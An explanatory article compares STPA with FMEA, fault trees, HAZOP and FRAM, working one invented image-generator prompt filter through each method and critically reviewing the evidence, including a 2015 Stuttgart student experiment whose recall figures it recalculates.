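# Comparing STPA with other hazard analysis methods on the same AI system: what the evidence shows and what is missing

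## What hazard analysis methods do, shown on one AI product

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, made before that harm occurs. Engineers carry it out on aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and power stations, usually during design, and turn what they find into safety requirements. More than 100 safety analysis techniques exist, but analysts regularly use only a few, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Most of the familiar ones are decades old. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) dates from 1949. Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) was developed in the early 1960s during Bell Laboratories' work on the Minuteman missile, and the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) also dates from the 1960s. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is newer, and the MIT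 engineer Nancy Leveson has developed it since 2004.

In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. They most often recommend STPA, arguing that it finds hazards the older methods miss. Checking that claim requires comparing the results of two methods, so each method's inputs and outputs matter.

### STPA in four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method in four steps. The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, which can be any outcome they consider unacceptable, such as death, injury, a failed mission, leaked data or a ruined reputation. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For example, the release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. Whether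 anyone dies of it depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. "Brake failure" would not qualify as a hazard because it names a component, so it belongs among the causes of hazards. The list should have at most seven to ten hazards.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary to analyse a generic AI developer that uses its own coding agents. One of the losses is the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, and one of the hazards leading to it is that the safeguards do not fit what the deployed model can do.

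In the second step, the analysts draw a control structure, which is a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, and the control actions and feedback that pass between them. Control actions, which are commands in a broad sense, run downwards, and feedback runs upwards. A controller can be a piece of software, a person or an organisation. Each one has a control algorithm, which is how it chooses actions, and a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. Feedback is meant to keep the process model up to date but can fail to do so. The diagram shows functional relationships rather than physical wiring. An arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew means that air traffic control can give the crew instructions, but the crew may not follow them.

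The third step goes through the control actions one by one and asks when each would be unsafe. There are four ways:

1. The controller does not give the control action, and that leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives it, and that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The control action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each answer is an unsafe control action, or UCA, and has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to one or more hazards. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic braking system "provides" the "brake command" "during a normal takeoff". The system is meant to brake, and braking is dangerous here only because of the context, the takeoff. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. Their claim covers only the categories, so an analyst can fill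 in all four and still miss the context that matters.

The fourth step identifies loss scenarios. A loss scenario explains why a controller would give an unsafe control action, or why a correct control action would not take effect (for example, because a wiring error keeps the brake command from reaching the brakes). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives an example that uses nearly all of the terms. A spacecraft's computer commands the thrusters to shut down while the craft is still descending towards a planet, which is the unsafe control action. The computer does this because its process model wrongly shows the craft on the ground. The error came from incorrect feedback. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors registered this as a touchdown. The lander crashes, which is the loss.

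Scenario writing has been the least structured part of STPA. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, kept the four steps and proposed a formal structure for scenarios, similar to the five-part form of a UCA, partly because newcomers may get stuck at that point. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divide the same work into three steps instead of four, with the losses and the control structure together in the first.

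### FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and FRAM

FMEA starts from a list of components and their functions, or from the steps of a process. A health-care version, in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, begins with a flowchart of some high-risk procedure. For each entry the team asks how it could go wrong (the failure mode), what would follow (the effect) and what would bring it about (the cause). One failure mode in Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, is a headlight switch that sticks in the "on" position in the cold. The team then gives three ratings from 1 to 10: S for the severity of the effect, O for how often the cause occurs, and D for how hard the problem is to detect with the checks already in place. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

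RPN = S × O × D

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. The output is a table of failure modes with their causes, effects and scores.

The detection scale confuses people because a high rating means a poor chance of detection. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced FMEA to machine-learning practitioners, printed the scale the other way round. Multiplying the ratings can also give very different risks the same score, as Barsalou illustrates with two cases. A threat to life that existing checks catch very well might score 10 × 6 × 2 = 120. A flaw that customers would hardly notice, and that no check catches, also scores 2 × 6 × 10 = 120. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook introduced an alternative called Action Priority, a lookup table that gives severity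 the most weight and detection the least.

FTA runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from a single unwanted event, the top event, together with a description of the design, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that would produce it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the logic. Gates join the events: an OR gate passes a fault upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. Suppose that D fails when A fails and, in addition, either B or C fails. With a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or", the tree is

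D = A · (B + C) = A·B + A·C

The main qualitative result is the list of minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Here they are {A, B} and {A, C}. The failure of all three would also make D fail, but that set is not minimal because D would still fail if either B or C were removed from it. Analysts who have failure rates can estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the cut sets. A fault tree is designed to cover one top event and only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, which can include human and software errors as well as broken hardware.

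HAZOP starts from the design intent, a description of what each part of a design is meant to do. A team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less", "late" or "reverse", to each part's intent and asks what each word would mean for that part. For example, "more" applied to the flow in a pipe means too much flow. If such a deviation from the intent could plausibly happen and could do harm, the team records its causes, its consequences and any protection the design already has. The output is a list of deviations, which can occur without anything breaking.

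SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP to software. The analyst applies five guide words to the flow of information between the parts of a computer-based system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists them as omission, commission, early, late and value. Omission means that a message never arrives, commission means that one arrives when it isn't wanted, and value means that it arrives with the wrong content. Each row of the resulting table gives a guide word, a deviation, its possible causes and effects, the means of detection and protection, and a justification or a design recommendation. The guide words overlap heavily with STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The main difference is that SHARD applies them to a flow of information, while STPA applies its types to a controller's command.

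Unlike the other methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) produces an account of how variations in everyday work combine, which is hard to divide into separate items. An analyst identifies the activities that make up a piece of work and how they depend on one another, then asks how each activity varies on an ordinary day. For instance, reviews may run late, or people may skim them when they are busy. The analyst then asks whether several such variations could combine to create a danger without any single control failing. Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to their AI developer and concluded that routine variation of this sort could gradually make the company's safeguards less well calibrated and less independent.

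### One prompt filter, analysed four ways

The following invented example shows what the methods produce. A company runs an image generator and forbids sexual images of real people. A prompt filter scores each prompt and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Prompts that pass go to the image model, and a second program, the image check, inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. A safety team writes the specification for both programs, including the kinds of content they must stop and the slang they must recognise. A product team builds the programs, sets the threshold, and reports the number of blocked prompts to the safety team each month. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) described a similar set-up in *Beyond the ML Model*, based partly on interviews with developers of text-to-image systems, but the findings and scores below are made up.

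For STPA, suppose that the company names one loss, L-1, harm to the dignity or reputation of a real person. The hazard is H-1: the product delivers sexual images of real people. The control structure has the safety team at the top, the product team under it and the prompt filter under that. Three unsafe control actions of the two teams are:

- UCA-1: The safety team issues an updated specification too late, when users are already sharing a slang term that gets past the filter [H-1].
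- UCA-2: The product team does not deploy an updated filter when the safety team has issued an updated specification [H-1].
- UCA-3: The product team raises the blocking threshold when the filter is already giving low scores to prompts in the new slang [H-1].

In one possible loss scenario for UCA-3, users switch to the slang and their prompts go through. The monthly report counts only blocked prompts, so the number falls. In the same month, other users complain that the filter refuses harmless requests. The product team concludes that few people are attempting anything forbidden and that the filter is too strict, so it raises the threshold.

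An FMEA of the filter starts from the filter's function, which is to block forbidden prompts and let the rest through.

| Row | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | Filter passes a forbidden prompt | User may receive a forbidden image | Filter does not recognise current slang | Monthly report of blocked prompts |
| F-2 | Filter blocks a permitted prompt | User cannot finish legitimate work | Threshold is too low | User complaints |
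| F-3 | Filter returns no score | Generator shows an error and makes no image | Server runs out of memory | Automatic alarm |

The team rates F-1 at 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection. The detection rating is poor because a report on blocked prompts helps little in finding the ones that got through. The risk priority number is 8 × 5 × 7 = 280.

For the HAZOP, the design intent is that the filter reads the whole prompt and blocks it if the score is above the threshold. The guide word "less" suggests that the filter reads only part of the prompt. It might cut off long prompts after 300 words and miss a forbidden request at the end (deviation D-1). "Reverse" suggests that a programming error makes the filter compare the score and threshold the wrong way round, so that it passes forbidden prompts and blocks harmless ones (D-2). In SHARD, both deviations would come under "value".

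The fault tree has the top event T, "a user receives a sexual image of a real person". It takes as given that somebody has asked for one and that the model can draw it. Both programs then have to let it through, which calls for an AND gate. Four basic events are enough for a small branch:

- s: the filter does not recognise a slang term
- u: the request sits in the part of the prompt that the filter does not read
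- i: the image check misjudges the picture
- c: the specification covers photographs and forgets drawings

The last of these appears on both sides of the gate, because the product team built both programs from one specification. The branch is therefore

T = (s + u + c) · (i + c) = c + s·i + u·i

with the minimal cut sets {c}, {s, i} and {u, i}. Two of them need a coincidence. The third needs only an omission in a document, and single-event cut sets like this are the weak links that NASA recommends looking at first. The reversed comparison from the HAZOP is missing from the tree. An analyst might leave it out on the ground that the first day of testing would expose it.

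### What counts as one finding

The four small analyses produced three unsafe control actions, three failure modes, two deviations and three cut sets. Very few of these findings match one to one across the analyses.

| Finding | Counterpart among the UCAs | Counterpart among the FMEA rows |
|---|---|---|
| F-1, forbidden prompt passes | UCA-1, UCA-2 and UCA-3 | (itself) |
| F-2, permitted prompt blocked | None | (itself) |
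| F-3, no score | None | (itself) |
| D-1, end of prompt unread | None | F-1, with a different cause |
| D-2, comparison reversed | None | F-1 and F-2 together |
| {c}, drawings forgotten | None | None |
| {s, i}, slang and image check | UCA-1 and UCA-2, in part | F-1, in part |
| {u, i}, unread text and image check | None | F-1, in part, with a different cause |

One FMEA row corresponds to three unsafe control actions (UCAs), and the other two rows correspond to none. F-2 and F-3 have no counterpart because the company named only one loss, and refused prompts and error messages do not humiliate anyone. If it had listed "users cannot do legitimate work" as a second loss, the STPA analyst would have had a reason to look for both. D-1 has no counterpart because the three UCAs belong to the two teams. An analyst who went one level down and treated the filter as a controller would probably have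 reached the unread text as a loss scenario. Either method could have produced {c}. In STPA it would be a fourth UCA of the safety team, and in FMEA it would be a row in an analysis of how that team drafts its specifications. It has no obvious place in the filter's own FMEA, because a filter that ignores drawings is working as specified.

The counts can also change without anyone learning anything new about the filter. An analyst could replace the three UCAs with one: the filter does not block a prompt when the prompt asks for a sexual image of a real person. The late specification, the missing deployment and the raised threshold would then become loss scenarios under it. The FMEA team could also split F-1 into a separate row for each of those three causes, which would take the FMEA from three rows to five. Together, these changes would move the tally from three against three to one against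 five in favour of FMEA. Both ways of recording the analysis are good practice.

Even within FMEA, the unit isn't fixed. Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part of the chain the analyst is looking at. "The filter does not recognise current slang" is the cause in row F-1. In an FMEA of the filter's word list, it would be the effect, and the failure mode would be something like "list lacks a current term".

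Weighting the findings by importance does not solve this problem, because the kind of weight available differs between methods. F-1 has a score of 280, and a cut set can have a probability if the data are available. An unsafe control action (UCA) has neither, only a link to hazards and through them to losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest using that link to rank the results, but all three UCAs in the example link to the same loss. A raw count of findings from two methods is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also say what they counted as one item, at what level of detail, and how they decided that two different items described the same problem.

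## The argument that STPA finds hazards other methods miss

The case for STPA rests partly on reported comparisons and partly on a theory of how accidents happen. In the terms that Leveson and Thomas use, the theoretical argument has four steps:

1. Many losses in software-heavy systems arise between parts that each work as designed.
2. FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP start from parts that fail or deviate from their intended behaviour.
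3. STPA starts from control relations, and so takes in both failures and unsafe interactions.
4. Analysts who use STPA will therefore find more of the hazards that matter.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies the argument to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Companies surround these models with input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident procedures. Mylius argues that these safeguards could interact in ways that nobody would notice by examining each one alone.

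### Losses in which nothing broke

Leveson and Thomas support the first step with examples of accidents. In one, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software, as designed, substituted a missile in a better position, and that missile was live. In another, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

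*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a more serious case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which everyone believed to be impossible. Earlier tests had ruled the reaction out, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The reaction produced gas, and an automatic protection system trapped it by closing the outlet to the flare, which it did to keep liquid out of the flare. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded even though all the safety devices had worked as designed.

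It is less clear what share of accidents happen this way. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, states that most major accidents now come from interactions among components operating as designed. Leveson more cautiously writes that many losses still result from component failures and that the newer causes are growing in number. Neither gives a count, but the argument holds as long as there are many such accidents, and the examples from aircraft and chemical plants make that believable. For frontier AI, Mylius relies on plausibility instead of a record of accidents.

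Machine learning also makes it harder to tell whether a part has failed. Thomas defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as specified in its requirements. Suppose the company in the image-generator example required its prompt filter to stop 98 of every 100 forbidden prompts. When the other two get through, the filter has still met its requirement, so by Thomas's definition nothing has failed. An FMEA team would still list "filter passes a forbidden prompt" as a failure mode. The same event can therefore support the first step of the argument or count against it, depending on how the requirement is written.

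### Where the older methods start

According to the handbook, the older methods handle complexity by taking a system apart, studying the pieces and combining the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops between them, and if an analyst can examine their interactions in pairs. Leveson and Thomas argue that software has made these assumptions much less safe. Thomas's thesis illustrates the consequence for FMEA with two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that begin with a failure and one for unsafe scenarios. FMEA analysts work through the first circle, usually one failure at a time, so they spend effort on failures that would hurt nobody and miss the unsafe scenarios in which nothing failed.

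HAZOP fits this description less well, and STPA's developers have classified it in different ways. The handbook groups HAZOP with fault trees as a method that follows chains of events, with deviations in place of failures. Five years earlier, Thomas had classed it with STPA as a systems-based method and acknowledged that it often captures causes other than component failures. Leveson now calls HAZOP "very powerful". The Moerdijk explosion shows why the classification matters. The flow of gas towards the flare deviated from the plant's design intent even though every device did what its designers wanted. A HAZOP team could have applied the guide word "no" to that flow, asked what might stop it, and identified the protection system as a cause.

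Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) have since adapted HAZOP to machine learning in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They concede that HAZOP has worked best on relatively simple systems, so they split the analysis into three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle and the inside of the model. At the lifecycle level, analysts examine tasks such as collecting data, labelling it and deploying the model. Some guide words take on new meanings, so "less" refers to an amount of data instead of an amount of water. Others are new, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. Analysts then look for causal links between the levels. For example, a labelling mistake can lower a model's accuracy, and the resulting misclassification can cause a crash.

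A HAZOP of this kind covers people and data flows as well as hardware. In the image-generator example, applying the guide word "late" to the specifications that the safety team sends to the product team produces the same finding as UCA-1, the late update. Qi and colleagues list eleven items, none of which is a manager or a regulator, but an analyst could add one. Qi and colleagues also describe HAZOP as easier to conduct and clearer to communicate than STPA, but they take that judgement from Sun and colleagues and did not test it.

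FMEA has changed in a similar way. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply the process version of the method to eleven steps of machine-learning development, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. Since the thing that can fail is now a step of work, their failure modes include several that STPA's supporters would call flaws of requirements, interaction or feedback:

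- The team requests too little data, or requests it so late that the season has changed.
- Integration with the rest of the product hides the model's failures or introduces new ones.
- Nobody collects feedback after deployment, so the model's performance drifts unnoticed.

Schmitt and colleagues do not intend the method to be used alone, and they leave demonstrating its benefits to later work. Their list still shows that the description "FMEA looks only at broken components" fits only some FMEAs.

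Thomas, who supports STPA, objects that SHARD and other software adaptations of HAZOP examine one data flow at a time, which can hide problems that arise only when several flows interact. He adds that HAZOP needs a fairly detailed design, so the analysis tends to come after the important decisions, when only patches are still practical. Qi and colleagues identify a limitation of their own method when they write that HAZOP assumes problems arise only through deviations from the intended design. If the intended design is itself unsafe, there may be no deviation to find.

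The monthly report in the image-generator example is a case of this. It correctly counts blocked prompts, which is its purpose, so a HAZOP team that compares the report with its purpose finds no deviation to record. An STPA analyst who asks why the product team would raise the threshold at the wrong moment has to ask what the team believed and where that belief came from, which leads to the report. The process FMEA team might also find the problem through the row on missing feedback, if they noticed that a report can arrive every month and still leave out the prompts that matter. The second step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form, because analysts using the older methods can find many interactions, but the methods' questions lead there less directly when every part meets its own specification.

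### Whether STPA covers everything the others cover

The third step includes the claim that STPA covers all the causes that older methods cover, and more. The handbook makes this claim on both theoretical and empirical grounds. STPA is based on an account of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats a chain of failures as one of several ways in which control can be inadequate. Leveson concludes that tools built on STAMP can include all the results of the older tools. The handbook also claims that, in every evaluation so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more. A footnote refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details.

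A company that accepted either version of the argument could stop doing its older analyses. Aviation authorities have treated whether STPA can replace those analyses as an open question. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sponsored a review in which experts from several regulators and NASA considered STPA both as a replacement for current methods and as an addition to them.

Leveson and Thomas write that the control structure diagram does not typically show purely physical relations, such as which components sit close together or how a fire would spread. Software components can also be related in ways the diagram omits. If the prompt filter and the image check were both built on the same pretrained model, they might share a blind spot, and a request that fooled the filter would be likely to produce a picture that fooled the check. The diagram has no arrow between the two programs because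 neither controls the other or reports to it. A fault-tree analyst who joins them with an AND gate has a more direct reason to ask whether a single cause could defeat both.

Supporters can reply that the diagram is only the starting point. When STPA analysts write loss scenarios, they also consider broken hardware, lost power, faulty sensors and commands that never arrive. Errors in the diagram often do little damage, according to the handbook. If an analyst mislabels a control action as feedback, the same problem turns up later, when the analyst asks what happens if that feedback is missing. Leveson also reports that at a fertiliser plant, the HAZOP had not adequately covered common causes that defeat redundancy, and STPA filled that gap.

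This reply answers the objection that STPA cannot express physical or shared causes, because an analyst who knows about the shared pretrained model can write it into a scenario. But the diagram did not prompt the analyst to think of the shared model, so someone who relied on the diagram alone could miss it.

### Being able to describe a hazard and finding it

The last step moves from what a method can express to what people will find with it. Let R be the set of scenarios that a method can express, and F the set that a particular team finds with it. The theoretical superset claim is

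R(FMEA) ⊆ R(STPA)

A team can find only what its method can express, so F lies inside R for each method. This does not imply that an STPA team finds everything an FMEA team finds (F(FMEA) ⊆ F(STPA)). For example, an STPA team might miss a cracked bracket that an FMEA team would find by going through the parts list.

Thomas's thesis shows that the gap between the hazards STPA can express and those analysts find with it was a practical problem. He wrote in 2013 that analysts had so far applied the method without rigorous procedures and could overlook dangerous contexts. His remedy was to break each context into variables and values and go through the combinations. For train doors, the variables might be whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. With two values each, they give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, and the analyst asks in each whether opening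 the doors is dangerous. This keeps analysts from forgetting a combination, but they can still miss a dangerous context if it depends on a variable nobody thought of.

Only comparisons can show how much teams find in practice, and STPA's supporters have varied in how confidently they describe that evidence. In slides hosted by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Leveson cited "controlled studies" as showing that STPA finds more causal scenarios. A presentation from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, repeats the claim almost word for word. Writing about STPA and HAZOP in 2026, Leveson said that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She still holds that experience in aviation, defence and the car industry shows that STPA is much more effective.

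Leveson considers the fertiliser plant study, which Jamal and colleagues reported in 2022, the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and generated 436 actions. A later incident involved a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had missed one contributing factor, the need to cut off a seal gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, tripped. A qualified STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the incident, using only information from before the plant started up. According to Leveson, this team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well, yet only it identified the causes of the incident.

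This case is evidence that STPA can find something important that a competent HAZOP missed. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers ran STPA on a system where an incident had already exposed a gap in the HAZOP. On that incident, STPA could not do worse than HAZOP. A fairer sample would also include plants where the HAZOP had caught a problem that STPA might miss.

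Leveson explains less favourable comparisons by saying that the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often new to their method and apply it badly. She adds that the systems are often very simple. Both points are reasonable, since a newer method has fewer experienced users and a simple system has few interactions to find. However, the first point narrows the claim that analysts using STPA will find more, so that it covers only well-trained analysts. Supporters could also use it to excuse any bad result, unless they say before a study how much training is enough.

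Mylius makes the more modest claim, based on one worked example, that STPA can identify causal factors that may be missed by the unstructured analysis described in frontier AI companies' safety frameworks. These frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He sees three advantages of STPA for AI systems. The control structure puts people, software and organisational processes into one model, which helps analysts notice when a technical weakness and a human one combine. The method also covers hazards that arise without anything failing. Finally, analysts can apply it at several levels of detail, from a software bug to conflicting incentives within a company.

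Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results. His example therefore supports using some systematic method, but not choosing STPA over HAZOP or FMEA. He answers the objection that current practice may already be good enough by arguing that nobody can readily check the coverage of an unsystematic search. Another objection is that STPA takes too much work, and he replies that a company can start with the losses it cares about most.

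He also proposes a pilot study in which one or two people would apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results with the hazards that the company's current techniques had identified. They would record the cost and judge the benefit by the new loss scenarios and the severity of the losses involved. This would show what STPA adds, but the company would also have to count the hazards that only its existing techniques had found to learn what STPA misses.

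### What the argument predicts

Researchers can test the argument by having one team use STPA and another use an older method on the same system. If the superset claim holds in practice, the STPA team will find every real hazard and cause that the other team finds. If the rest of the argument is right, the STPA team will also find some that the other team misses, and most of these will concern interactions, flawed requirements and organisation. The two teams should mostly agree about broken parts.

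The superset claim would be false in practice if well-trained STPA analysts regularly missed real hazards that the other team found, even though STPA could have expressed them. The explanation based on control relations would be weaker if STPA's extra findings were spread across the same kinds of problem as the shared findings, because extra effort or a stronger team would explain that pattern equally well.

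STPA analysts often include managers and other teams in the control structure, while an FMEA of a prompt filter may stop at the filter. The strongest evidence against this argument would be a study in which a HAZOP or process FMEA team had the same scope as the STPA team, including the managers, the specifications and the monthly reports, and found the same interactions. STPA's advantage would then come from its wider scope, and a company could get the same benefit by widening the scope of the method it already uses.

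## What a controlled comparison is, and the 2015 Stuttgart experiment

How well a study can test these predictions depends on its design. Studies of STPA fall into three kinds: demonstrations, same-system comparisons and controlled comparisons.

In a demonstration, analysts apply one method to one system and report what they found. *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems* (Abdulkhaleq, 2017) reports three demonstrations of an approach built on STPA: on a cruise control simulator that used a Lego robot, on BMW's adaptive cruise control and on a fully automated driving system at Continental. Demonstrations show that engineers can use a method on a real product and get requirements from it, but they can't show that the method is better than another because the analysts applied only one.

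In a same-system comparison, analysts apply two or more methods to one system, but the researchers don't control who uses which method or under what conditions. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) is one example, and the fertiliser plant study is another. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a third, an FAA-sponsored review in which about 20 experts applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard assessments. The experts found flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. This is good evidence that the earlier teams missed something, but weaker evidence that STPA made the difference, since a fresh team might have found the same flaws by doing a second FMEA.

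In a controlled comparison, the researchers decide who uses which method, preferably at random. They give everyone the same system and documents, keep training and time equal (or balance the differences so that no method benefits), and score all the results by one rule. If the results still differ between methods, the method is the most likely reason. But this conclusion holds only for the kinds of people and systems in the study, and only for what the scoring rule measures.

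Searches up to December 2026 found one controlled comparison of STPA with older methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran the experiment at the University of Stuttgart in the autumn of 2014 and published it in 2015.

### Three groups, three methods, three systems

The participants were 21 students, 16 of them on a master's programme and five in the last year of a bachelor's degree. All had some experience with software in embedded systems (computers built into machines). They rated their experience of safety analysis as low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Five had some background in safety analysis, three with fault trees and two with FMEA.

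Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided the students into three groups of seven and had each group analyse three systems, using a different method each time. The systems were a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the traffic collision avoidance system that warns pilots of other aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre. The experimenters rated the complexity of these systems as low, medium and high respectively.

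| System | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Collision avoidance | Group A | Group C | Group B |

Each group first attended a one-hour lecture on safety engineering. Before each analysis, the group had two hours of training in the method, with half an hour on theory and the rest on exercises. It then had up to two hours to do the analysis. The groups worked in separate rooms, on paper, so that the quality of software tools would not affect the result. The students did not know the hypotheses. Towards the end of a session, the group members compared their individual results and agreed on a joint list.

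The lists contained software safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to keep the system out of danger. An example would be "The controller must not open the doors while the train is moving." Every group had to turn its findings into requirements, whichever of the three methods it used, so the experimenters could count the same thing for each method.

The common unit may still have favoured STPA, because an unsafe control action converts almost directly into a requirement. The analyst takes "the controller opens the doors while the train is moving" and forbids it. Turning a row in an FMEA table into a rule for the software takes more thought. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage because each tree covers a single unwanted event, and a group could draw only a limited number of trees in two hours.

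### What the groups found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored each list on two measures. Recall was the number of requirements on the list divided by the total that the groups reported with all three methods. Coverage was the number of types of requirement on the list, such as those about missing inputs or missing feedback, divided by the number of types found with any method. They also recorded the time taken.

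| Mean over three systems | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The coverage figures labelled as means in the paper's text (0.30, 0.60 and 0.70) are medians, and they make FTA look worse than the means do.

After each session the students also rated the method on twelve statements, which the experimenters grouped under applicability, understandability and ease of use. The next table gives the p-values for each pair of methods. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equal. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner treated values below 0.05 as significant.

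| p-value | FTA and FMEA | FTA and STPA | FMEA and STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Time | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Applicability | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Understandability | 0.675 | 0.347 | 0.176 |
| Ease of use | 0.707 | 0.137 | 0.064 |

On effectiveness, STPA beat both older methods and FMEA beat FTA. STPA also took significantly longer than either of them.

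The students considered STPA more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003). The abstract omits this and reports no significant difference in applicability, while the paper's conclusion contains both statements. Some individual answers were less favorable to STPA. For ease of understanding the notation, the median rating was the top score for FTA and FMEA and 4 for STPA, and students rated FMEA the easiest to learn. The understandability ratings for FMEA deserve little weight because the answers to its four questions agreed so poorly with each other that they may not measure a single thing (Cronbach's alpha was 0.30, and the paper names 0.70 as sufficient).

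Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had hypothesised that STPA would be both more effective and more efficient. They concluded that it was less efficient, but they had defined efficiency as time alone, which ignores how much each group found. Dividing mean recall by mean time puts STPA first, with 0.23 per hour against 0.21 for FMEA and 0.16 for FTA, though its lead over FMEA is only about 10 per cent.

The published mean, median and standard deviation for each method are enough to work out its three session times, assuming whole minutes. The STPA sessions took 112, 115 and 120 minutes, the FMEA sessions 90, 93 and 99, and the FTA sessions 80, 86 and 98. One STPA group therefore used the full two hours and may have run out of time. The FMEA and FTA groups all stopped with at least 20 minutes left, so the time limit does not explain why they did worse than the STPA groups.

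### What "recall" measured

The three recall means add up to exactly 1.000. Under ordinary recall, a requirement found by two groups counts for both, so the figures should add up to more than 1 whenever the lists overlap.

The individual scores settle how the experimenters calculated the figure. STPA's median recall was 0.455 and its mean was 0.443, so the other two scores add up to 3 × 0.443 − 0.455 = 0.874. The standard deviation of 0.038 fixes the gap between them, which makes them about 0.400 and 0.474. The same calculation for FMEA and FTA gives all nine scores, and there is only one way to sort them into three systems so that each system adds up to 1:

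| | FTA | FMEA | STPA | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 3, 3 and 4 |
| Another | 0.211 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 4, 6 and 9 |
| The remaining one | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.455 | 2, 4 and 5 |

The summary figures do not show which row belongs to which system, but the raw data Abdulkhaleq and Wagner put online should. The true counts could be multiples of those in the last column, such as 6, 6 and 8. Either way, "recall" in this experiment was each method's share of all the requirements on the three lists.

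This kind of share doesn't depend on how much the groups' lists overlap. Suppose the counts in the middle row really were 4, 6 and 9. If the STPA group's nine requirements included everything the other two groups found, there would be nine different requirements in all, and the STPA group would have found every one. If the lists didn't overlap at all, there would be 19, and the group would have missed ten. Its score is 9/19 = 0.474 in both cases, so the published recall figures can't be used to test the superset claim. A complete lack of overlap is implausible, since any group that analyses train doors will probably think of the moving train, but the figures don't show how much of the FMEA lists the STPA groups missed.

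The shares also do not depend on how many requirements a complete analysis of the system would produce. If it would produce 100, the three groups found 4, 6 and 9 per cent of them, but the score is still 0.474. Measuring true recall, the share of all existing requirements that a group finds, requires an outside estimate of the total, which the experiment did not have.

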